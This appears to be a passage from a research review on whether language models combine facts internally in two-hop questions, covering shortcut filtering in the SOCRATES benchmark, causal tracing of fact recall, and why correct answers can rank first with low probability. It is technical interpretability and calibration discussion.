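
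### Three routes to the capital

Franz Schubert was born in Vienna and spent most of his life there, so texts about him often mention the city. A model that has learned to expect "Vienna" near "Schubert" can name the capital of his country of birth without identifying the country as Austria. There is some evidence that models store such links. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work by Ju and colleagues on editing facts inside models. Editing one fact should also change the answers to two-hop questions that depend on it. When it doesn't, the cause is often a set of "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last. Such direct recall, which Liu and colleagues compare to intuition, seems to matter more in weaker models and on harder questions.

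A model can also guess the right answer from a person's name alone. Someone called Shohei is probably Japanese, so Tokyo is a good guess. The model may still go through Japan to reach Tokyo, as Shalev and colleagues' results for invented people suggest. In that case it guesses only the first fact and still carries out the second hop. The guess is a shortcut in the strict sense only if the model goes straight from the name to Tokyo. Either way, the right answer doesn't show that the model knew the person's birthplace.

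Finally, a model can favour a common answer whoever the question is about. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Qwen 2 72B. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born, the model correctly answered Albert Einstein. But it gave the same answer to "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", which mentions neither a person nor a date. Similarly, a model that favours London will correctly name the capital of a person's country of birth whenever that person was born in the United Kingdom.

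### Filtering out the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to exclude all three routes. They used it to test 41 models, the newest from 2024.

To exclude memorised links, they dropped a question if any name for its subject appeared in the same document as any name for its answer. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text, as a substitute for the private data used to train most of the models.

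To exclude questions that a model could answer by guessing from a name, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name of the person or university alone. If either was right, they dropped the question. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, is one of their examples of a person whose name doesn't reveal the country.

To control for common answers, they tested each model on the full question and on versions with the subject or the whole description of the bridge removed, as in the Einstein example. If a model got both the full question and a stripped version right, they excluded that question for that model. They also excluded replies that listed several candidates or stated the bridge before the answer.

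The check for common answers gives a model no credit for a correct answer it could have guessed, even if it got there by combining the facts. A wrong answer to the same question still counts as a failure, so the success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly among those where it knows both facts. Apart from the exclusions, it is one minus the compositionality gap. The two best models scored as follows:

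| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are close to the scores for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country.

Yang and colleagues also made an unfiltered comparison set with almost the same mix of question types. Without the filters and the exclusions, latent composability was about three times as high on average. *Opening the Black Box* concludes that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory. That may be too strong, because removing every pair that shares a document also tends to remove famous people, so the filtered questions could be harder even for a model that never uses shortcuts.

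### Why countries work better than years

The scores include only questions where the model knew both facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap between countries and years. Using Patchscopes, Yang and colleagues could read the bridge from Mistral 7B's vectors more often when it was a country than when it was a year. One possible explanation for the gap, then, is that the model often fails to form a clear bridge when the bridge is a year.

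They speculate that models more often see facts about countries together, or already combined, during training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the effect of such exposure in small GPT-2 models. They trained the models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as when a person's friend was born. Models that had seen only the biographies answered up to 97% of single-hop questions correctly, but about 1% of two-hop questions.

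Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to as much as 76%, while accuracy on questions about everyone else stayed at 1 to 2% in all nine versions of the experiment. The added text helped only if some of it left out the friend's name, as the questions did.

Even the 76% may not reflect a general ability to combine facts. The added text contained two-hop facts about the same people, so the models could have memorised direct links. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular individuals.

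The two studies kept different things out of the training text, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the scores above 80% for countries. Karmim and colleagues chose the friends of the unexposed people from the same unexposed group, so the second fact never appeared in combined text either. In the country questions, the person or university never shared a document with the answer, but Cambodia's national anthem, for example, can come up in texts about many Cambodians. The model may learn from these texts to look up the anthem whenever Cambodia is implied, and then do the same for a person or university it has never seen with the anthem.

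The 8-layer model described earlier behaved this way. It usually answered correctly when only the first fact was new to two-hop questions, but failed when the second fact was new to them. Few texts connect a person with the Nobel laureate of their birth year, so models would get little practice with years. This explanation fits all three studies, but it is an inference that has not been tested on ordinary training data.

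### What this means for studies of capitals

Most of the detailed evidence on small models comes from questions about capitals, and success rates on those questions are a poor guide to two-hop recall in general. For instance, if SOCRATES had equal numbers of known facts for countries and years, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45% on the two types combined instead of about 8%. The internal mechanism may also differ between question types.

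Shortcuts are also especially hard to rule out in questions about capitals. Yang and colleagues checked *Compositional Celebrities*, an older set of questions about the countries and years in which celebrities were born. In 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. This was true of all 468 questions about capitals. Shalev and colleagues used similar questions. Biran and colleagues removed guessable answers but not possible memorised links. The same problem probably affects the questions about world cities, where the capital of the city's country became readable so early in Gemma-3-4B-it, since many documents will mention both Zurich and Bern.

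However, finding the celebrity and the answer in the same document shows only that a shortcut is possible. They also appeared together for 100% of questions about the country's latitude, rounded to a whole number. Small numbers appear in almost any long document, so this is hardly evidence that models memorise a link between the celebrity and the number. At the other extreme, the celebrity and the answer shared a document for only 21% of questions asking for the country's name in Urdu. Researchers could use such questions to study birth countries with less risk of shortcuts, provided the model knows the Urdu names.

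### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Shortcuts can distort findings about a model's internal mechanism as well as its success rate. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, showed this for single-hop prompts in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. These are old models, but the problem of mixed samples doesn't depend on their age. The study distinguishes four scenarios, with these examples from GPT-2 XL:

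| Scenario | Prompt and prediction | How they selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | A Wikipedia sentence, cut where the next word is not a name or number |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (correct answer: Berlin) | An obscure subject, and a prediction that appears for only one wording |
| Heuristics recall | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan | An invented subject, a prediction that appears for at least five wordings, and one detectable cue |
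| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | A well-known subject, a correct prediction that appears for at least five wordings, and no detectable cue |

A prediction "appears" for a wording if it is among the model's top three predictions. Saynova and colleagues separated well-known subjects from obscure ones using a threshold of 1,000 Wikipedia page views.

They looked for three kinds of cue. For names, they gave the model a prompt such as "Hirashima Hideyoshi is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether Japan was among its top ten predictions. To detect a preference for common answers, they replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checked whether the model gave the same answer. They also looked for text shared by the subject and the answer, as when GPT-2 XL predicted that Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".

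This study counts a prediction as confident if it stays the same when the prompt is reworded, regardless of its probability. Guesses and heuristic predictions didn't have to be correct, and those about invented people had no correct answer. The study therefore shows how models arrive at different kinds of prediction, and applying its findings to correct guesses is an inference.

Saynova and colleagues compared the scenarios using causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's embedding, which usually makes the original prediction less likely. It then restores the original internal values one token and layer at a time and measures how much of the lost probability comes back. If a lot comes back, that part of the model matters for the prediction.

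For exact recall, the MLP blocks in the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most, as in the standard account of fact recall. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Heuristic predictions didn't depend strongly on any one position.

In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It made almost no difference for heuristic predictions.

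### How pooling the scenarios misleads

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average result again pointed to the middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token, although 67% of the examples did not involve exact recall.

Suppose, for example, that restoring those blocks recovers 60% of the lost probability for exact recall but only 5% for the other two scenarios. If exact recall makes up one third of the mixture, the average recovery is about 23%. If no other part of the model recovers more than 15%, the blocks look like the main source of the answers, even though they hardly matter for two thirds of them.

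Real datasets may have this problem. CounterFact is a widely used set of factual prompts, and research on recall often relies on 1,209 of them that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that the model may have used heuristics on 510 of these, and only about 478 looked like exact recall. They consider Geva and colleagues' conclusions largely valid, but think the reported effects average over exact recall and guesswork. For example, the effect Geva and colleagues report for blocking the subject, up to 60%, lies between the effects for exact recall and guesswork.

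Within the scenarios, Saynova and colleagues based their main results on the predictions with the highest probabilities. When they repeated causal tracing on those with the lowest, the last token of the prompt mattered more. They suggest that their method may not separate confident from unconfident predictions well enough, or that models work differently when the probability is low. If models do work differently, findings from high-probability answers may not apply to a correct answer with a probability of 30%.

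Two-hop studies run the same risk when they keep every correct answer. If the bridge is clearly readable in most of them, the average will suggest that the model works in two steps, even if a minority are guesses, and it can't be used to identify which ones are.

### Do names still matter when the context gives the country?

A name might also pull the model towards the wrong country even when the prompt states the right one. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages. One type of prompt described someone travelling to a country on business and asked which official language they should use on local government forms. The researchers compared these prompts with direct questions about the same facts.

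Putting the fact in context generally lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most on questions about capitals, native languages and headquarters, and hardly at all on questions about continents. Replacing invented names with real ones had no consistent effect. In English prompts, the origin of the name also made little difference. For example, Gemma-3-4B scored between 77.0% and 77.7% whether the names were English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese.

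These results suggest that a Korean name doesn't usually override a stated destination such as Germany. They don't show that models ignore names when asked where someone was born. The travel prompt states the country and uses the name only as a placeholder, but if a model doesn't know the person in a birthplace question, the name may be its only clue.

### What a co-occurrence filter can miss

The filter in SOCRATES can't find a document that was in a model's private training data but not in the public collections. Yang and colleagues therefore also searched Google for the country questions and removed any whose subject and answer appeared together on a page. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions, but their success rates fell by an average of just 3% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 80% to about 78%. A few missed documents are therefore unlikely to explain the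 high scores.

OLMo 7B allows a stricter test because its developers published its training text in the order it was used. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions where the model could recall each fact at some point in training, the answer wasn't guessable, and the subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo answered 13 of them (12%) correctly at some point, and 12 of those only after it had learned both single facts. This is good evidence that a small model can sometimes combine facts without a memorised link. But a question counted as a success if any of 557 saved versions of the model answered it correctly, so a few of the successes could be luck.

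A more serious objection is that a shortcut may not need a shared document. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that many of Llama 3 3B's correct two-hop answers had no detectable bridge, meaning the intermediate answer. The director was almost never detectable when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, but the English opposite nearly always was when the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish.

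They found that this difference depended on the geometry of the model's vectors. For each type of question, they looked for one fixed vector that, added to the subject's input embedding, would roughly give the answer's unembedding vector. The better this worked for a type of question, the weaker the trace of the bridge ($r^2 = 0.65$).

A co-occurrence filter could miss such a route. Suppose a model has learned from separate texts that the monument Taq-i Kisra and Baghdad are both connected with Iraq. It could then add "Iraqi" to "capital", as in the additive explanation, and answer "Baghdad" even if no document mentions both the monument and the city.

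Khandelwal and Pavlick relied mainly on the logit lens, which didn't detect the bridge in the early layers of Gemma-3-4B-it. Patchscopes and an intervention supported their findings, but the correlation between geometry and mechanism across question types doesn't show that the model adds a fixed vector.

Testing a model on invented facts avoids the need to filter documents. Balesni and colleagues used fictional people and real programming languages, so no earlier text could have linked a person to the creator of their favourite language. They argue that shortcuts can't produce above-chance accuracy in this experiment, and that the correct answers therefore show the model can combine facts. The experiment rules out a memorised link between the person and the answer, but not the additive explanation, because training could have moved the person's vector towards the language and everything associated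 with it, including its creator.

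## How can the right answer rank first with a low probability?

When a question asks for a capital city, the right answer can rank first with a low probability because the model gives much of the probability to words that aren't capitals, or because it gives several capitals almost the same probability. The two invented next-token distributions below show these cases for a question about the capital of the country where an Austrian composer was born. Vienna leads with 28% in both.

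| Next token | Mixed words | Rival capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 28% | 28% |
| Austria | 20% | 0% |
| the | 16% | 0% |
| located | 8% | 0% |
| Berlin | 7% | 24% |
| Budapest | 3% | 20% |
| Prague | (in other capitals) | 14% |
| Other capitals | 4% | 14% |
| All else | 14% | 0% |
| **Vienna's share of the probability given to capitals** | **67%** | **28%** |

In the mixed-words case, Vienna is four times as likely as Berlin, a logit lead of 1.39. The layers have largely separated Vienna from the other capitals, but they still leave substantial probability on words that are not capitals. In the rival-capitals case, all the probability is on capitals, but Vienna's logit is only 0.15 above Berlin's.

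A small change to one logit would overturn either answer. Adding 0.2 to Berlin's logit would put Berlin first in the rival-capitals case. The same change would leave Berlin far behind in the mixed-words case, where adding 0.4 to Austria's logit would make the model answer "Austria".

### When the country competes with its capital

Austria is the bridge entity, and the model gives it a 20% probability as the answer. Bridge entities also competed as answers in the failed questions that Yu and colleagues studied, but here Austria ranks second.

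Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed this competition layer by layer. They gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and applied the logit lens to the last token after each layer. The country appeared at layer 9, where it was more likely than the capital, but the capital overtook it at layer 10. In GPT-2 large, the capital became as likely as the country at layer 22, and their probabilities stayed close until layer 27, when the country's fell sharply.

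The MLP block at layer 10 of GPT-2 small seems to cause the change from the country to its capital, although the block's output points towards neither. Lv and colleagues used linear regression to separate what the block adds from what it passes on from the attention heads. Within the plane of the two words' unembedding directions, the added part closely matched the direction from the country to the capital (cosine similarity 0.946). Adding it therefore lowers the logit for "France" and raises the logit for "Paris". If this effect is weak, the capital may rank first by only a small margin.

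The prompts in this experiment name the country, so they need only one hop. A two-hop question may leave the model fewer layers in which to raise the capital's probability above the country's, which would make Austria and Vienna more likely to end up with similar probabilities. The experiment did not test this.

### Other wordings and other continuations

In the mixed-words case, "the" and "located" don't contradict Vienna. The sentence could continue "the city of Vienna" or "located on the Danube", but a next-token measure counts both words against the right answer.

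*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in which different strings for the same thing share a fixed total of probability, so each gets less than the idea as a whole. In one example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but it loses probability to "Bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't listed. The effect is strongest for rare strings. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

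Their correction divides an answer's probability by its probability without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral lead-in})}$$

The neutral lead-in might be "the answer is:". A rare string is also unlikely after this lead-in, so the score no longer penalises it for being rare. This correction raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 17.2% to 42.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 50.4% to 44.7% on ARC Easy, another science set.

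Better accuracy doesn't prove that competing wordings caused the errors, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out. They instead work out the most that other wordings could matter. If the listed answers have a total probability of $m$, other wordings can hold at most $1 - m$. They can't change which listed answer comes first if

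$$1 - m < p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two listed answers.

Suppose the listed answers are the names of capitals. In the rival-capitals case, $m = 1$, so no probability is left for other wordings that could put Berlin ahead. In the mixed-words case, $m = 0.42$. The remaining 58 percentage points far exceed Vienna's 21-point lead over Berlin, so Berlin could in principle be more likely overall if enough of the sentences that start with "the" or "located" ended in Berlin. That is unlikely when Vienna is four times as likely as Berlin as a direct answer, but the next-token probabilities alone can't rule it out.

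Sampling complete answers can help show whether a model is unsure of the answer or only of its wording. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which measures how widely complete answers are spread over different meanings. The researcher samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, so "Vienna" and "the city of Vienna" count as one. With five samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all five agree, to 2.32 bits, when all five differ in meaning. It would usually be high if the model is torn between rival capitals, but could be low if the next token is uncertain only because the same answer can be worded in several ways.

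### The wording of the prompt

The probability of words like "located" depends heavily on the prompt. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small tended to continue "The capital of France is" with safe words such as "not". When they put the country first, as in "France's capital is", "located" became the top word at layer 9 for almost every prompt. The country's probability at that layer fell from as much as 50% to 5%.

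The difference between the two word orders disappeared when the prompt included one or two example countries with their capitals. One attention head then attended strongly to the capitals in the examples, which may help the model treat a city name as the expected kind of answer. The examples were about other countries, so they couldn't have supplied the capital of France.

Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the effects of format and knowledge in six models, the smallest with about 6.7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing a model the possible answers without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy rose by only 6 percentage points. Adding the question raised the total probability by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. The smallest model, GPT-3 curie, was most accurate with the prompt format that put the least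 probability on the listed answers. A rise in probability after a prompt change is therefore poor evidence that the model has recalled the fact better.

### When other capitals come close

Competing bridge entities could produce the rival-capitals case. Under the mixture formula discussed earlier, a model that divides its weight among Austria, Germany, Hungary and Czechia will divide its answer probability among Vienna, Berlin, Budapest and Prague. Shalev and colleagues' results are consistent with such a split but don't establish it.

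Uncertainty about the second hop should make different wrong answers likely. If a model has identified the country as Austria but is uncertain about its capital, Salzburg should get more probability than Berlin. Similarly, for someone born in Australia, Sydney should take some of the probability from Canberra.

Alternatively, the model may have only a weak signal about the composer, on top of a general preference for certain capitals. Suppose everything it has learned about him adds just 0.5 to Vienna's logit. Without this signal, the probabilities in the rival-capitals case would be Berlin 27%, Budapest 22%, Vienna 19% and Prague 16%. Vienna would therefore rank first only because the model knows a little about the composer.

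A researcher could check this by removing the composer's name from the question, as Yang and colleagues did to detect common answers. If Berlin, Budapest and Prague remain likely, the model probably gives them high probabilities regardless of the composer. If they become much less likely, the name must have helped to raise their probabilities, as it would if the model were uncertain about the composer's country of birth.

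*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of how a general preference could enter the output. When Pythia 410M was less confident, its output tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text. The paper also reports token frequency neurons in the last layer, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

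This evidence concerns all tokens, so it applies more directly to "the" than to "Berlin", and extending it to popular capitals is an inference. One of the neurons also lowered confidence by suppressing common tokens rather than promoting them, because the model already favoured them more than their frequency justified.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer. South Africa has three capitals, Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein, so a model asked for the capital of the country where Desmond Tutu was born may split its probability among them. Its top answer can then have a low probability even if the model recalls both the country and its capitals correctly.

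Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested this with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. For example, a question might ask for one person who received a certain award between two given years. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, while a confidence score based on agreement between sampled answers fell from 51.3 to 35.9. A score based on the probability of the generated answer fell less, from 77.6 to 71.0.

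The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the agreement score fell by 5.6 points, than in the 70B model, where it fell by 15.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the right answers and so alternate between them more. If so, low confidence should be less common in small models than in large ones as a result of a question having several right answers.

One proposed method adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers. When questions had different numbers of right answers, this sum separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than agreement did. But in the rival-capitals case the sum could approach 100%, although only Vienna is correct. The method doesn't distinguish a model that can recall several right answers from one that is guessing between wrong ones.

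### How the last layers lower confidence

The last layers can lower the probability of an answer that the model has already found. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues observed that the right capital became much less likely in the final layer. Most attention heads in that layer attend to the first token of the prompt, and some copy common words such as "the" and "and" from it into the last token's vector. The final MLP block then moves the vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted by their frequency.

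When the researchers blocked this attention, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 15.51%. It rose to 25.93% when they also subtracted the MLP block's push.

They call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism and suggest that models learn it because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lowering $p$ from 90% to 70% when the model's top prediction is right increases the penalty by 0.25, while raising $p$ from 0.1% to 1% when the top prediction is wrong reduces it by 2.3, about nine times as much. Some hedging can therefore lower the total penalty even if most predictions are right.

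The explanation for the final MLP block's effect is tentative. Lv and colleagues call the hypothesis anecdotal, and they could compare the block's effect on the output with token frequencies only in GPT-2 models. In Llama-2-7B, the attention heads in the last layer helped the right answer, and only the MLP block lowered it.

This mechanism can also change the ranking, because it favours the most common words. If "the" gains enough probability, the model will write "the" instead of "Vienna". Vienna's lead over Berlin should change much less, since neither word is that common.

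### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons can lower confidence without favouring any particular word. They work through the normalisation step just before the unembedding. In GPT-2, this step, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the final vector $x$ and divides the result by roughly its standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

(The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, and the formula leaves out some learned weights.) Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding maps a few directions in this vector to almost zero. Entropy neurons write mainly in those directions, so they lengthen the vector but add almost nothing to any word's score. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks every part of the vector, including the part that favours Vienna. The logits move closer together, but their order stays the same.

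Suppose that entropy neurons halve all the logits, and that the table's 28% for Vienna is the result. The distributions before and after would be:

| Next token | Mixed words, before | Mixed words, after | Rival capitals, before | Rival capitals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 50% | 28% | 40% | 28% |
| Austria | 25% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| the | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| located | 4% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
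| Berlin | 3% | 7% | 29% | 24% |
| Budapest | 1% | 3% | 20% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that each unlisted token has 1% in the mixed-words case after halving. In the rival-capitals case, Prague has 14% and each other capital has 2%. Vienna stays first throughout, but in the mixed-words case Vienna's share of the probability given to capitals falls from 93% to 67%, so even this share depends partly on how strongly the last layer scales the logits.

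To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 small at their average activation and measured the effect on the model's loss, both normally and with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. In Llama-2 7B, fixing entropy neurons changed how spread out the probabilities were but rarely changed the top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues also report similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

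One of the GPT-2 neurons slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented much larger losses on confident wrong ones. When a passage appeared twice in a row, limiting this neuron's activation reduced the output's entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by up to 70%. The effect can therefore be strong, but continuing a repeated passage is a very different task from recalling a capital.

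Later studies mostly support this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that these neurons stopped working in a version of GPT-2 Medium whose normalisation could no longer rescale the vector. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), which used questions that came with a supporting text, disabling 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect.

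However, entropy neurons can also affect which answer ranks first. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. Disabling entropy neurons made some models switch between the remembered answer and the one in the prompt. The composer question contains no rival answer to copy, so this effect may matter less there. None of these experiments used two-hop questions, and it is unknown how much entropy neurons contribute to a low probability for Vienna.

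### Temperature and multi-token answers

Users can also scale the logits by setting the sampling temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax (see the survey *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026). A temperature of 2 halves the logits, which turns each "before" column in the table above into the "after" column next to it. The top answer stays the same, but probabilities recorded at different temperatures are not comparable.

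Answers of several tokens raise another problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(y) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_j \mid \text{question}, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

If a name has three tokens and each has a probability of 70%, the whole name has a probability of only 34%, although no single step looks very uncertain. Holtzman and colleagues describe a common adjustment that averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For this name, the average corresponds to 70% per token.

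When several names share a first token, measuring only that token makes the answer look more certain than it is. For example, a 40% probability for "San" could consist of 22% for San José and 18% for San Salvador.

### Chat tuning

Training a model to act as a chat assistant can greatly raise the probability it gives the right answer. On one-hop questions about capitals, Lv and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B gave the right capital a probability of 29.11%, while the chat version gave it 76.60%. They suggest that this training weakens the anti-overconfidence mechanism, because people prefer the name of a city to a safe but uninformative continuation.

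The mechanism persists in the chat version, though, where the final MLP block still lowered the right answer. Entropy neurons are also an unlikely explanation, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar properties.

The chat model may simply be better at giving the expected kind of answer. If tuning removed every word that isn't a capital city from the mixed-words case and changed nothing else, Vienna would rise from 28% to 67% without any added knowledge of the composer. The same change would leave Vienna at 28% in the rival-capitals case.

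A higher probability after tuning may not mean that the model is right more often. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect calibrated answers from models trained only to predict text. The theory doesn't cover models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, though they could still be calibrated. Gemma-3-4B-it, which gave Austin a probability of 92% in the Dallas question, is instruction-tuned, and the untuned version might give the same answer with a much lower probability.

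## What does a low-confidence correct answer show about the model's knowledge?

One correct answer with a probability of 30% doesn't show whether the model had hidden knowledge or was lucky. A calibrated model gets about 30 out of 100 answers with that probability right, and those 30 could be recalled facts, guesses or a mixture. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the question and see how the probabilities change.

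### What calibration leaves open

Suppose two calibrated models each give 100 answers with 30% confidence and get 30 right. The first model is equally uncertain about every question. The second recalls the fact on 20 questions, but its last layers lower the answer's probability to 30%. It guesses on the other 80 and gets 10 right. The two models are equally well calibrated, but two thirds of the second model's correct answers are recalled facts.

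If a model recalls the fact in a share $k$ of its answers, and its guesses are right at a rate $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{k}{k + (1-k)\,g}$$

For the second model, this is $0.2/0.3$, or 67%, compared with 20% before anyone checks the answer, so a correct answer is some evidence of recall. But calibration only fixes the denominator at 0.3. Since $k$ can range from 0 to 0.3, the share of correct answers that are recalled could be anything from none to all.

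Knowledge can also be partial. If a model is asked for the capital of a footballer's country of birth and has narrowed the country down to three equally likely options, it should give each capital about 33%, and it will be right about a third of the time. The low probability then accurately reflects the model's knowledge.

### The wrong answers that studies leave out

A study that keeps only correct answers would keep 30 of the first model's answers and discard 70 that came from the same internal state. If researchers could read the bridge entity for 60% of the 30 correct answers, they might conclude that it explains the successes, even though they could read it just as often for the other 70. Biran and colleagues avoided this problem by including incorrect answers.

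Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined wrong answers to single-hop questions from PopQA, a question set that covers entities from famous to obscure. For each wrong answer, they compared how strongly the middle layers favoured the correct first token and up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. With the logit lens, the correct token scored higher than every decoy for 23 to 42% of wrong answers in eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chance would give about 11% with eight decoys, and a control classifier trained on random labels reached 10 to 15%.

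A substantial minority of wrong answers come from internal states that contain a trace of the right one. It is less clear which answers these are, because only 10 to 16% of failures passed the test for this trace with all three reading methods.

Ruscio and Thompson describe the final choice by its margin, the logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival:

$$M = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

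A correct answer with a close rival has a small positive margin, and a near miss has a small negative one. Part of the margin comes from the model's average preference between the two tokens across all questions. This preference favoured the wrong token in 67 to 82% of failures and was linked to how common tokens are in text. A correct answer can therefore have a small margin because the model's general preference for another word offsets some of its support for the correct one.

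Ruscio and Thompson also raised the correct token's support in each failure to the level typical of the model's successes. The correct token then ranked first in 83 to 92% of cases, but this doesn't show that the models knew the answers, because the edit itself supplies the correct token. Among failures with similar margins, the edit worked less often on those with a readable trace than on those without one, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

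A better sample of low-confidence answers would include near misses. Researchers could compare questions where the right capital leads by 0.1 logits with questions where it trails by 0.1. If the bridge is equally readable in both groups, its readability doesn't explain why the model answers only one group correctly.

### How well probability tracks correctness

Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, are often well calibrated on factual questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two factual question sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems. The study sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with 1 billion parameters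 or fewer.

The proposed explanation is that training removes simple errors in confidence. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence would reduce its training loss. This argument applies to questions that resemble the training text. Two-hop questions with no written middle step may be rare in that text, so a model that is calibrated on trivia isn't necessarily calibrated on these questions.

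The confidence in that study also differs from the probability of a first token. In the mixed-words example from the previous section, Vienna has a first-token probability of 28%, but it has 67% of the probability given to capitals. If "the" and "located" mostly lead to the same capitals in the same proportions, about 67% of the model's complete answers will mean Vienna. A model calibrated on meanings would then be right about 67% of the time on such questions, compared with about 28% on questions like the rival-capitals example.

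Chat tuning often makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It sorts the probabilities of all four options into ten bins and averages the gap between probability and accuracy, so an error of 0.066 means an average gap of 6.6 percentage points.

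| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

From the first column to the last, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points in all three models, but their probabilities became much less reliable. These averages don't show how often a tuned model is right when its top answer has a probability of 30%, and choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question is a different task from recalling a capital.

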